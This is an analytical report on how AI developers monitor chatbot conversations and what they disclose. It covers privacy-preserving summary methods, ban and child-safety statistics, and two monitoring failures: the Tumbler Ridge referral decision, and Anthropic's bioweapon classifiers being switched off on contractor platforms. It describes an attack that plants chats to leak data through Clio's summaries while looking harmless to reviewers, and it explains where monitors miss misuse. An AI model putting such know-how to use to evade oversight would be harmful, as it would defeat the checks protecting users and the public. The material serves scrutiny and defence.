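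Random sampling is the strongest part of Anthropic's case. Suppose a study uses one conversation in every thousand. An attacker who needs 49 planted chats in the sample would have to create about 49,000. The target's conversation would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being included, however many chats the attacker planted. This makes an attack on a particular person very unlikely to work. Sampling is less reassuring if the attacker has thousands of possible targets and doesn't mind which one is exposed. Human review is weaker protection than it sounds, because the researchers also built a version of the attack whose results look harmless to a reader.

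On balance, the attack shows that Clio's automated check can't provide much protection, but not that the pilot exposed anyone. Since so much of the protection comes from sampling, a developer should disclose how heavily it samples.

### A limit that can be proved

Clio's designers relied on tests because they found it hard to apply a formal guarantee to written descriptions. The best-known guarantee of this kind is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change a published result. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, use the standard definition. Take two datasets, *x* and *x*′, that are identical except that one contains a single extra record. A method *M* is differentially private if, for every possible set of results *E*,

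Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ

Here Pr means probability, e is about 2.718, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails. The important number is ε (epsilon), often called the privacy budget. Smaller values of ε mean stronger privacy.

For example, suppose a report would have a 10% chance of mentioning a certain illness if one patient's conversation were left out of the data. With ε = 1, and ignoring δ, including the conversation could raise that chance to at most about 27%. With ε = 0.04, the limit would be about 10.4%, so a reader would learn almost nothing about whether the patient's conversation was included. With ε = 10, e^ε is about 22,000, so the formula allows any probability up to 100%. A developer that says it uses differential privacy therefore discloses little unless it also publishes ε.

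Developers achieve the guarantee by adding random noise. To release a single count with ε = 0.04, a developer would typically add or subtract about 25. This would hardly affect a count of 50,000 flagged conversations, but it would make a count of 20 useless. Every further figure calculated from the same conversations uses up more of the privacy budget. Differential privacy therefore works well for a few large totals, which include many of the useful statistics about a monitoring system, but poorly for rare events.

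Google researchers developed Urania, which applies the idea to written summaries. It groups conversations much as Clio does, but adds noise when choosing the centre of each group and when counting its members. It drops any group whose noisy count is too low. A model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and Urania adds noise to the keyword totals. Another model writes the summary from only the most frequent keywords. Since that model never receives the conversations, it can't leak details from them, even if it fails to follow its instructions.

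This protection makes the summaries less detailed. Liu and colleagues compared Urania's summaries of a public set of chats with those of a simplified Clio that had no such protection. Urania produced about 3,700 clusters at their weakest privacy setting and about 300 at their strongest. Its coverage of the topics that the unprotected method found fell from 72% to under 8%. Even the strongest setting was not very strict, because its separate privacy budgets add up to an ε of about 5, which allows a result to become roughly 150 times more likely.

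The losses were also uneven. One small increase in privacy removed 11% of the summaries but reduced topic coverage by 36%, which suggests that whole kinds of conversation disappeared. The researchers could not tell which kinds, but unusual ones, including abuse, seem the most likely. AI judges preferred Urania's summaries in 62% to 70% of direct comparisons between the two sets, but gave both sets very low marks when scoring them separately.

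Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania. With ε = 25, the share of correct answers fell from 100% to between 15% and 51%, depending on the model. With ε = 50, it was between 58% and 100%. Values of ε this large give almost no formal guarantee of privacy, yet the noise at ε = 25 still gave more protection than Clio's automated check. One of the three researchers, Peter Kairouz of Google, also helped create Urania. That is a reason to look carefully at the comparison, although it doesn't change the attack's results against Clio.

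Google has since used Urania on real conversations. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), published in November, its researchers analysed 2.1 million conversations in which people used Gemini to make or edit pictures. They kept ε at or below 0.04 across all their statistics combined. Random sampling helps here too, because most conversations never enter the analysis. After dropping clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, the researchers still had about 800, including architectural floor plans, school worksheets and pictures of people crying with celebrities in convenience stores. However, the noise prevented precise comparisons of the language people used in different categories.

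This is much stricter than anything in Urania's original tests, and it shows that a company with enough data can publish a fairly rich picture of usage under a tight limit. But the limit protects each conversation rather than each user. It grows with the number of conversations a person has in the data, so for someone with 100, an ε of 0.04 becomes 4, and e^4 is about 55. Liu and colleagues had already named protection for whole users as an open problem. Such protection matters particularly for sensitive subjects, since a person with a chronic illness may ask about it many times.

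*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, October 2026), a method that also comes largely from Google, is designed to recover some of the lost detail. It starts with a list of questions that analysts want the data to answer. A model identifies the attributes the questions involve, such as a patient's symptoms and the tests a doctor suggests. SHIP then builds a set of categories for each attribute, partly from the data and partly from a model's general knowledge, and sorts the conversations into them. Instead of summaries, it releases a synthetic table, whose rows are artificial but reproduce, with noise, the patterns in the real ones. An outsider can use the table to see which tests go with which symptoms, which is hard to learn from separate cluster descriptions.

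Chen and colleagues gave an AI agent the output of each method and asked it factual questions about WildChat. With ε = 1, it answered 63% correctly from SHIP's table and 6% from Urania's summaries. With ε = 5 the figures were 53% and 7%, and with ε = 10 they were 59% and 7%. A higher ε means weaker privacy and should improve the answers, so SHIP's decline from 63% suggests that differences of several points are mostly chance. The gap between the methods is far too large to be chance. But the test favours SHIP, which was built to answer such questions, while Urania is meant for exploring data without knowing what to look for. SHIP also did poorly when asked for the full sequence of topics in long conversations, which someone studying harmful projects that people divide into steps might need.

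### OpenAI's fixed categories

OpenAI also decides on its categories beforehand. For a 2025 study with the Harvard economist David Deming, it automatically removed personal information from messages and had models sort them into those categories. HBS AI Institute gives the sample as about 1.1 million conversations, while OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* mentions 1.5 million. No one on the research team saw what users had written. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, the researchers worked in a "data clean room", a secure system that ran only approved queries and returned results only for groups of at least 100 users. The study left out business and education accounts, people under 18, and anyone not logged in.

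OpenAI now updates such figures regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026, again from individual accounts only. OpenAI adds differentially private noise to the published totals and describes this as an addition to its other protections.

Fixed categories produce counts that outsiders can compare from month to month, which Clio's shifting clusters do not, and they leave no free text in which a model could repeat a private detail. But they can only cover what somebody thought of in advance. Clio found the search-engine spam network even though nobody had created a category for it.

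Annamalai and colleagues suggest two possible weaknesses in OpenAI's method, though they tested neither. The 2025 study used five classifiers with up to 333 labels each, so an unusual combination of labels might single out a conversation. An attacker could also plant chats to push a small group over the 100-user minimum. The researchers chose Clio because Anthropic had published enough about it, including its prompts, for them to build a copy, while OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had published too little about their comparable systems. Anthropic was therefore criticised for a weakness that competitors who disclosed less may share.

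## What do the main developers now disclose, and how do they compare?

Anthropic publishes fuller enforcement figures than OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI, while Google and Microsoft explain in more detail how they monitor business customers. OpenAI publishes counts of its child-safety reports and government requests, but its transparency page has no figure for bans. The xAI figures below come from a letter to a US senator and a lawsuit. Anthropic reports how many accounts it closed, but neither its transparency page nor OpenAI's gives the recall of the company's monitors, meaning the share of abuse they catch.

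The table leaves out Meta and the Chinese developers. Entries marked "Not checked" are other gaps in the comparison, and the company may well publish the missing information. xAI changed its name to SpaceXAI in July 2026 (Michigan Public, 2026), but most of the documents use the older name.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft (Azure) | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods named | Classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching, blocklists, user reports | Classifiers, hash-matching, user reports | Classifiers, usage-pattern analysis, manual checks | Classifiers, pattern detection, AI review of samples | Monitoring of public exchanges with Grok |
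| Products covered | All services; the EU report does not list the API | Ban count not split by product; EU report covers parts of Claude.ai | Gemini app, Gemini API and Google Cloud, under separate rules | Models sold through Azure; other products not checked | Grok |
| Retention | No text kept for approved API customers; other periods not checked | 30 days for Fable 5 and Mythos 5; up to two years for flagged chats | App: 72 hours for temporary chats, up to three years for reviewed ones; API: 55 days; Cloud: up to 30 or 90 days | No storage for approved customers; usual period not checked | Deleted chats removed within 30 days, with safety exceptions |
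| Human review | Of flagged material | Of flagged material; by the customer's staff under one enterprise scheme | Yes, but large Cloud customers are mostly exempt | When AI review is not enough; approved customers exempt | Not checked |
| Bans | No count on its transparency page | 11.4 million, January–June 2026 | Not checked | Not checked | 52,222 accounts removed in 2026 by mid-July |
| Appeals | Process described; no count on its transparency page | 398,000 appeals, 42,000 reversals | Process described; count not checked | Customers can usually explain or fix the problem; count not checked | Not checked |
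| Child-safety reports | 126,597, January–June 2026 | 15,079, January–June 2026 | Not checked | Not checked | Over 127,000 in 2026 by April, or 73,604 by July |
| Referrals to police | Over 200 in the third quarter of 2026 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Error rates | A relative improvement, for 2024; later data not checked | None in its EU overview; data file not checked | Not checked | A warning that accuracy may fall without human review | Not checked |
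| Cross-conversation methods | Records of each account's violations; a new system in preview | Summaries of accounts, clusters of conversations | Usage-pattern analysis, flags on whole projects | "Abuse pattern capture" | Not checked |

### Large changes, few explanations

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, which is the largest number in the table and one of the hardest to interpret. It banned 1.45 million in the previous half-year, so the total rose nearly eightfold. Its two earlier totals were 1.1 million and 690,000. Anthropic gives no reason for the sudden rise.

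In August 2025 Anthropic described the people it might ban as those who had violated its usage policy. By January 2026 it had added people who broke its terms of service or its policy on supported regions, which may have helped to double the number of banned accounts from 690,000 to 1.45 million. The wording was the same in July 2026, when the number reached 11.4 million, so a wider definition doesn't explain that increase. Anthropic may have started closing accounts that software opens in bulk, or a new classifier may have caught far more ordinary rule-breaking. Users would need to know which it was to judge how likely they are to be banned.

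The appeal figures are more informative. People filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, or about 3.5 for every hundred bans, almost the same ratio as before. Reversals rose much faster, from 1,700 to 42,000. Anthropic says it reversed bans in about 4% of appeals in late 2024. The rate was about 3% in late 2025 and nearly 11% in early 2026.

This could mean that Anthropic's bans became less accurate as they became more numerous. Its staff may also have become more generous on appeal, or one faulty rule may have hit many innocent users before somebody fixed it. Some appeals decided in one half-year were presumably also filed in the one before. Outsiders can't tell which of these explanations is right, though a sentence from Anthropic might have settled it.

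Anthropic's child-safety figures are better because it breaks them down by how it found the material. It sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the first half of 2026. Hash-matching produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier that looks for previously unknown images produced 2,018. Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar conduct. A company that relied on hash-matching alone would therefore have missed many cases. The three groups add up to 14,825, and Anthropic doesn't explain the other 254. Readers also can't calculate the increase from the second half of 2025, because Anthropic then counted pieces of content (5,005) instead of reports.

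OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the same six months of 2026, up 69% from 75,027 a year earlier, counted in the same way. OpenAI explains how it counts reports (one user or one image can lead to several) but not why the total rose.

OpenAI's total is more than eight times Anthropic's, but this doesn't reliably show which service has more abuse. OpenAI's products can generate images and video, while Claude accepts images but, according to Anthropic, produces only text.

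xAI has published conflicting figures. Fernández (2026), who handles government affairs for the company in the Americas, told Senator Charles Grassley on 22 April that it had sent NCMEC over 127,000 reports so far that year, after more than 135,000 in all of 2025. In July, according to Quartz (2026), xAI put the total for 2026 at 73,604 in a lawsuit against one of its users. A running total can't fall, so the company must have counted different things or made a mistake. One possibility is that the April figure includes reports it sent twice. NCMEC had told xAI in late 2025 that its reports lacked details the police needed, and by 10 January the company had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users.

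The usefulness of the original reports is disputed. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm suing xAI, alleges that NCMEC found 90% of the company's reports unusable by police because xAI had left out information that would identify the user. Fernández concedes only that "certain details" were missing and told the senator that every report filed in 2026 has the fuller data. NCMEC counted more than 133,000 reports in 2025 that had some connection to generative AI but too little information to show how anyone had used it. A company can therefore file many reports and still give police little help.

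OpenAI and Anthropic also report the requests for user data that they receive from governments. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 620 requests for information such as names and payment details, 146 for the content of chats, and 28 in emergencies, up from 224, 75 and 10 in the previous half-year. It doesn't explain this increase either, but it does report that in late 2025 it disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests and only one of the 10 emergency requests. Both companies give national security requests only as wide ranges. OpenAI reported 0 to 249 for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic, which publishes its figures a year late, reported 0 to 99 for 2024.

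None of these numbers includes referrals. Rijo's figure of more than 200 in one quarter is a much better guide to whether a chatbot company might report a user.

### The contract decides the monitoring

Business customers often get different monitoring from the public, and from one another. For example, a bank might use Google Cloud under a negotiated contract, known as a Master Agreement. If it uses an ordinary Gemini model, Google runs classifiers on its traffic but by default doesn't log its prompts for abuse monitoring. If a small firm is on Google's standard online terms, Google may keep its suspicious prompts for up to 90 days, and Google employees may read them.

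The rules change if the bank chooses a more powerful model. With Argon (Cyber Permissive), a version of Gemini 4, Google may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days inside the bank's own cloud environment, but no Google employee may review them. With Claude Fable 5, Google logs everything for up to 30 days, and the bank must agree to share the data with Anthropic. Google also logs everything with OpenAI's GPT Astra models, although some model makers can exempt approved customers.

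Google gives one technical clue about how it looks for patterns in Argon's traffic. Its software turns the logs into "anonymized shingles", which are short, overlapping runs of text that let a program find near-copies without comparing whole documents. Shingles would probably help connect sessions in which an attacker reused the same prompt, but they would help much less if someone split a task into differently worded requests. On the Gemini API, Google may also send a whole project for manual review if it "consistently exhibits suspicious activity".

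Microsoft's documentation is more useful in some respects. When Microsoft's software finds signs of abuse, the company may sample the customer's prompts and answers for review. An AI model reviews the sample first, without storing the text. Employees who review flagged material look up individual requests, with a manager's approval each time. Employees in the European Economic Area review material from deployments there.

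Customers allowed to switch off storage also avoid human review, but Microsoft may still run automated checks as messages arrive. If these find severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to accept human review or risk losing access. It warns that it may set stricter conditions for switching off monitoring on some advanced models. A customer can confirm that storage is off through a setting in its account, which makes this one of the few claims about monitoring that someone outside the developer can check.

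Microsoft also keeps a dated list of changes to its documentation, which shows that it added a description of AI review in November 2024 and extended the document to a wider group of models in October 2025. If Anthropic kept a similar list next to its ban figures, outsiders could at least see whether a jump in bans coincided with a new method.

Microsoft does not share its customers' prompts with OpenAI, whose models it hosts, whereas Google requires customers who use Anthropic's Fable 5 to allow Google to share theirs with Anthropic. Microsoft's customers get more privacy, but if someone split a harmful project between ChatGPT and an OpenAI model on Azure, OpenAI could see only the ChatGPT part.

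OpenAI has a similar blind spot among its own customers. It lets some API customers keep their text out of its abuse-monitoring logs, with rare exceptions for images and files. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its safety systems for customers with zero data retention assessed each interaction individually. It announced a new system, Private Safety Processing, to close the gap.

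According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's zero-retention system is meant to find patterns of misuse across related interactions and send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal. Anthropic, by contrast, requires 30-day retention. If OpenAI's approach works, it weakens the argument that developers have to keep customers' text to detect this kind of misuse. But OpenAI was still testing it with early customers, and outsiders would need to know how much misuse it catches compared with a system that keeps logs to judge it.

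Members of the public can't negotiate these terms. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), human reviewers read some chats to improve the product and some to enforce the rules. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. Turning off the Keep Activity setting stops Google from using future chats to improve its models, unless the user submits feedback. Reviewers may still read chats for safety reasons when the setting is off.

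Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours. The hypothetical user in the first section waited two days between his questions, so Google would still have had the first when he asked the second. If he had waited four days, Google would probably have deleted the first by then, unless it had kept the chat under its exception for preventing abuse.

The privacy policies of OpenAI and xAI reveal less. OpenAI tells European users that it may monitor "any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms". Because this describes only what the company may do, it would be accurate even if OpenAI scanned just 5% of chats. xAI tells Europeans that it uses their content to detect illegal activity and breaches of its terms. According to the policy text recorded by ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents, xAI also promises to remove deleted chats within 30 days unless it needs them for legal, compliance or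 safety reasons.

So an outsider can find out which rules apply to a particular bank, but Google and Microsoft don't disclose in these documents how much of their traffic falls under each set of rules. If most of the traffic came from exempt customers, the detailed descriptions of human review would apply to less than half of it.

### Reports under EU law

EU law requires OpenAI and Anthropic to report on content moderation, including their use of automated tools. In its report for 2024, OpenAI said it scanned every image and video uploaded to its consumer services for child sexual abuse material, and a person checked what the software found before OpenAI reported it. Another system, a simple form of cross-conversation detection, recorded each account's violations and sent automatic warnings, and repeated misuse could lead to a ban. OpenAI's investigators also searched for particular kinds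 of abuse, such as fraud.

Under the report's heading for accuracy and the possible rate of error, OpenAI wrote that the latest version of its moderation model had improved by 42% on the area under the precision-recall curve. This measure summarises how precise a classifier remains as it catches more of the abuse. OpenAI gave neither the starting point nor the result, so the rise could have been from 0.50 to 0.71 or from 0.20 to about 0.28. The measure, like the AUC, also covers all thresholds and not just the one the company used.

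For 2025 the details are in data files, and OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* has only two sentences on automated tools, which assure readers that people and safeguards supplement the software. The letter's notes on counting are more useful. OpenAI records warnings under the heading for suspended service, so the total for suspensions includes people who only received a warning. OpenAI also counts each action separately when it takes several against the same piece of content.

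The notes also explain how OpenAI calculates response times. It takes the median for a broad category from the medians of its subcategories, without weighting them by volume. Suppose it handled 1,000 reports of one kind in one hour each and two reports of another kind in 99 hours each. The median for the whole category would be given as 50 hours, although all but two of the reports took one hour.

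Anthropic's EU figures cover only May to December 2025, and only the parts of Claude.ai that fall within the law. Its overview lists the classifiers and hash-matching already described but gives no error rates. Anthropic complains that the EU's templates don't always suit a service like Claude.ai. The complaint is fair, since thousands of people can see and report a public post but not a private chat with a model. Anthropic's worldwide ban count covers different products, places and periods from its EU figures, so readers can't use one to check the other.

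Under its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google will notify users once it confirms that they have broken the rules, and anyone whose account is restricted can appeal through a link. OpenAI, as noted earlier, says only that it "may" notify them.

OpenAI also invites outsiders to report harmful content and aims to review their reports as quickly as possible. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested the reporting form in September 2025. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, talked to ChatGPT about self-harm and eating disorders, and then reported harmful answers. Nearly all of the reports went unanswered, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test was small, and OpenAI could have reviewed the reports without replying. Still, it is the only case here in which someone outside a company tested part of the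 pipeline the company had described.

The EU may soon require more disclosure. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

### Threat reports

Threat reports collect case studies of people a developer has caught misusing its models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers seven operations, mainly scams and covert influence campaigns. In the scam cases, OpenAI describes who seems to have been responsible, what they did with its models and how much harm they may have caused.

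The cases show a good deal about what OpenAI's investigators can see. In a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men, some scammers asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer for this operation, so it can evidently connect activity on the two products. It linked another group of accounts to mainland China partly because the users wrote in simplified Chinese and were mostly active during Chinese office hours.

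How the investigations began is much less clear. In one operation, scammers posed as law firms that could recover money for fraud victims. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms issued public warnings about it. OpenAI doesn't reveal whether its monitors found the accounts or whether the warnings led its staff to them. The difference matters because a case that began with an outside warning is no evidence that the classifiers work.

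Anthropic's latest report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), is longer and more alarming. Published in September, it covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rewrite the malware until those products no longer detected it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them Ukrainian, and reached some victims through companies that run hotel Wi-Fi.

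Anthropic describes the group's methods in far more detail than its own monitoring. It doesn't disclose what first drew its attention to the group or how long the group had been using Claude by then. The group had already stolen more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency, which suggests it had been active for some time. In another case, criminals used one victim's stolen AI access key to attack others for roughly three weeks. If developers disclosed the time from first misuse to ban in every case, readers could see whether monitoring was getting faster.

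The choice of which cases to publish hides even more. Anthropic warns that its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. That selection makes sense for other companies' security teams, who need to learn about new methods, but it doesn't show what the typical holder of one of the 11.4 million banned accounts had done.

The reports also can't include anyone who escaped detection. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which it says have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber work. The safeguards may well be the reason, but the report would look the same if skilled attackers had used those models without being caught.

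Even when a developer catches people misusing its product, it often has to rely on what they say about their own activities. The romance scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI cautions that it could not verify this, and scammers reporting to their bosses have reasons to exaggerate.

Developers also publish system cards, documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's contain the results of safety evaluations and of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Such tests can show how a safeguard handles prepared examples, but not how much real abuse gets past it. One of Anthropic's screening systems was found to refuse 0.05% of production traffic. Unlike the test results, that figure describes real use, but it includes both correct and mistaken refusals, so it isn't an error rate.

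### Models that run elsewhere

Some developers release their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can run a copy. When people run a copy on their own computers, the developer never receives their conversations, so it can't scan them, ban users or estimate how common abuse is. The developer can still monitor any chatbot or API it operates, and a cloud company that hosts the model can monitor its customers' use, as Google does with other companies' models. A ban count from a developer of open models would therefore cover only use of the developer's own service.

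In one of OpenAI's cases, a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The reports described a much larger effort against critics of the Chinese government, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own machines. OpenAI could see that work only because the user had asked ChatGPT to edit the reports.

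## What did two known failures reveal that outsiders could not have seen?

Outsiders could not have seen how OpenAI decided which users to report to the police, or that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off on some of its platforms for eleven months. OpenAI's rule drew public attention after a mass shooting in Canada, and Anthropic described its failure in an August 2026 report. OpenAI's staff knew their rule and could have published it, but Anthropic could not have disclosed its gap at the time because it did not know about it.

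### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company had identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities". CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law and policy clinic, describes the flagged conversations as scenarios involving gun violence. Human reviewers looked at whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account, but its staff decided against referring the case to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

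On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home and then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. She then apparently killed herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 people were injured. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack.

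Sixteen days later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. She wrote that in June 2025 the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. She said OpenAI had since made the criteria more flexible and would have referred the account under the new ones. Experts in mental health and behaviour, she added, now helped with difficult cases.

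The letter disclosed a second failure. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who open new accounts, but it missed the attacker's second ChatGPT account. The company discovered that account only after her name became public, and then reported it to the police. CIPPIC refers to "various accounts", so there may have been more. O'Leary doesn't reveal what the attacker wrote on the second account, so outsiders can't tell from the letter whether it contained another warning that OpenAI missed.

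OpenAI promised the Canadian government that it would keep improving its referral criteria, set up direct contacts with Canadian police and point distressed users to local help. It also promised to get better at detecting repeat offenders, periodically reassess the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence, and work on transparency about its reports to the police. Its referral count for the third quarter of 2026 was a step towards that transparency.

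Lawyers also took an interest within weeks. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026), a page on the law firm's website, invited victims' families to get in touch and suggested that OpenAI "potentially knew about the shooting before it happened". That claim goes beyond the known facts, since OpenAI maintains that it saw violent material but no imminent plan. A court could settle this by ordering OpenAI to hand over its reviewers' notes, which would be much better evidence than a letter written after the shooting.

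### What would have exposed OpenAI's rule?

Recall and precision, the usual measures of a monitor, would not have exposed this failure. The software caught the account, reviewers confirmed the violation and OpenAI imposed a ban, so the case would have counted as a success on both. The weakness was in a later decision that neither measure covers.

Publishing the wording of the threshold would have been of limited help. In June 2025 OpenAI was looking for "credible and imminent planning", and it now looks for "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The phrases are nearly the same, yet by OpenAI's own account they lead to opposite decisions about the same user. The old wording is also uncertain, because The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quotes the company as requiring a "credible or imminent plan". If "or" is correct, a credible plan would have been enough even if it was not imminent.

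Regulators would learn more from worked examples. A regulator could give each developer the same twenty invented case files and ask which ones it would refer. Some files would name a target but no date, and others would include questions about weapons but no target. Specialists in threat assessment could then object to the answers before a real case arose. The regulator might have to keep the answers confidential, because someone planning an attack could learn from them what to leave out.

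Statistics on referrals would be more useful if they included the cases that staff considered referring but didn't. Suppose a company bans 5,000 accounts for violent content in a year, considers reporting 400 of them and reports 20. With those figures, a regulator would know that there were 380 close decisions, and an auditor could read some of them. The Tumbler Ridge account would have been in that group. But an auditor who read 40 of those 380 files at random would have had only about a one-in-ten chance of picking it, and might have agreed with OpenAI's staff.

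The best opportunity to correct the mistake may have come later. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had consulted experts on its criteria "several months ago", so at least some of this work came before the attack. If the company had already loosened the criteria by the end of 2025, it could have reviewed the cases it had declined to refer. She mentions no such review in her letter. OpenAI evidently still had enough information in February to judge the account by the new criteria, so it probably could have done so in December. A regulator could ask every developer when it last changed its referral criteria and how many old cases it then reopened. Developers could answer without disclosing anything about individual users.

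An auditor could also have tested the system that missed the second account by opening accounts, getting them banned and then returning with the same or slightly altered details. The share of returning accounts that the developer caught would measure the system's recall for ban evasion. OpenAI found the attacker's second account once it had her name, which suggests that it already held information connecting the two accounts, although it may not have been able to link them without the name.

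It is much harder to argue that disclosure would have prevented the shooting. OpenAI would have had to publish its practice before June 2025, critics would have had to notice the problem, and the company would have had to change its rule in time. The police would then have received a report, eight months before the attack, about violent conversations that mentioned no date and possibly no target. They might have intervened or found nothing they could act on. A looser rule would also have sent them to people who were never going to hurt anyone, which is the main privacy objection to more referrals. Earlier disclosure could more plausibly have started the argument about the rule before anyone had died.

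### Anthropic's eleven-month gap

AI developers pay people to talk to their models and judge the answers, then train the models on those judgments. Anthropic finds many of these workers through outside vendors. The workers type questions and get answers much as customers do, so a dangerous answer to a worker matters just as much as one to a customer.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that the company had not monitored these workers for biological weapons misuse. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic deployed its first models with blocking classifiers in May 2025. These classifiers are meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but until April 2026 they did not run on any traffic through the human-feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access,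 and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of them could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating a fixed set of answers.

The cause was a single software setting that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no record of suspicious traffic reached a reviewer. The failure would have been easy to overlook, because a platform that produces no flags looks the same to a reviewer whether all its users are behaving well or the scanner is off.

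The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the workers. Many could not have screened out "even CB-1 threat actors", Anthropic's term for individuals or small groups with limited resources who want known kinds of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job as a red-teamer with a vendor.

In a smaller incident, contractors did abuse their position. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few people at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that gives software access to a model. They used it for work nobody had assigned them. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. The contractors obtained no model weights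 or customer data.

### How much did the later review establish?

Anthropic could investigate the longer gap only because it had kept the conversations. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the eleven months for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

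This is fairly reassuring about the 62 transcripts but less so about the red-teaming ones, because Anthropic thought an attacker could have used a red-teaming job as cover. If ten of the 378 had been real attempts to get help with a weapon, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43% of the time. Even a reader who came across one might not have recognised it, since a good red-teamer and a real attacker ask similar questions.

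The transcripts Sonnet 5 flagged can't show how much it missed, which is true of any monitor. Staff could have estimated its recall by giving it a set of dangerous conversations and counting how many it caught. An outsider would need that figure to know how much to trust the review.

Anthropic thinks the gap very probably did not increase real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The cybersecurity blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) gives the reasoning that substantial help with a biological weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks. The newsletter writer thezvi is less sure of this in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). An attacker may be stuck on one step, and a single good answer might get them past it. The typical length of 133 million exchanges is also weak evidence about the rare user who is an attacker.

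The discovery led Anthropic to correct an earlier safety assessment. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapon as "very low but not negligible", based partly on the real-time classifiers and the manual vetting of users who were exempt from them. At the time, about 50,000 people were in effect exempt without any vetting by Anthropic. The company now acknowledges that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has raised its risk rating for that period to "low".

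Readers can't do much with the new rating because, as thezvi points out, the line between "low" and "very low" does not seem to be strictly defined. The number of people affected, the dates and the faulty setting are far more useful, since another company could use those facts alone to check its own systems for the same fault.

### How to find a gap that the company has missed

Anthropic could not have disclosed the gap before finding it, and publishing it while it was still open would have been dangerous because attackers would have learned which job to apply for. Disclosure could have helped only indirectly, by making the company measure something it had not been measuring.

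A requirement to publish overall coverage might not have been enough. Suppose a developer counts 10 billion customer exchanges in a year and scans 99% of them. If it forgets to include its contractors' 133 million unscanned exchanges, it will report 99% in good faith. Including them would lower the figure only to 97.7%, which would alarm few readers. A separate figure for each way of reaching the model would show 0% coverage for the contractors' platforms.

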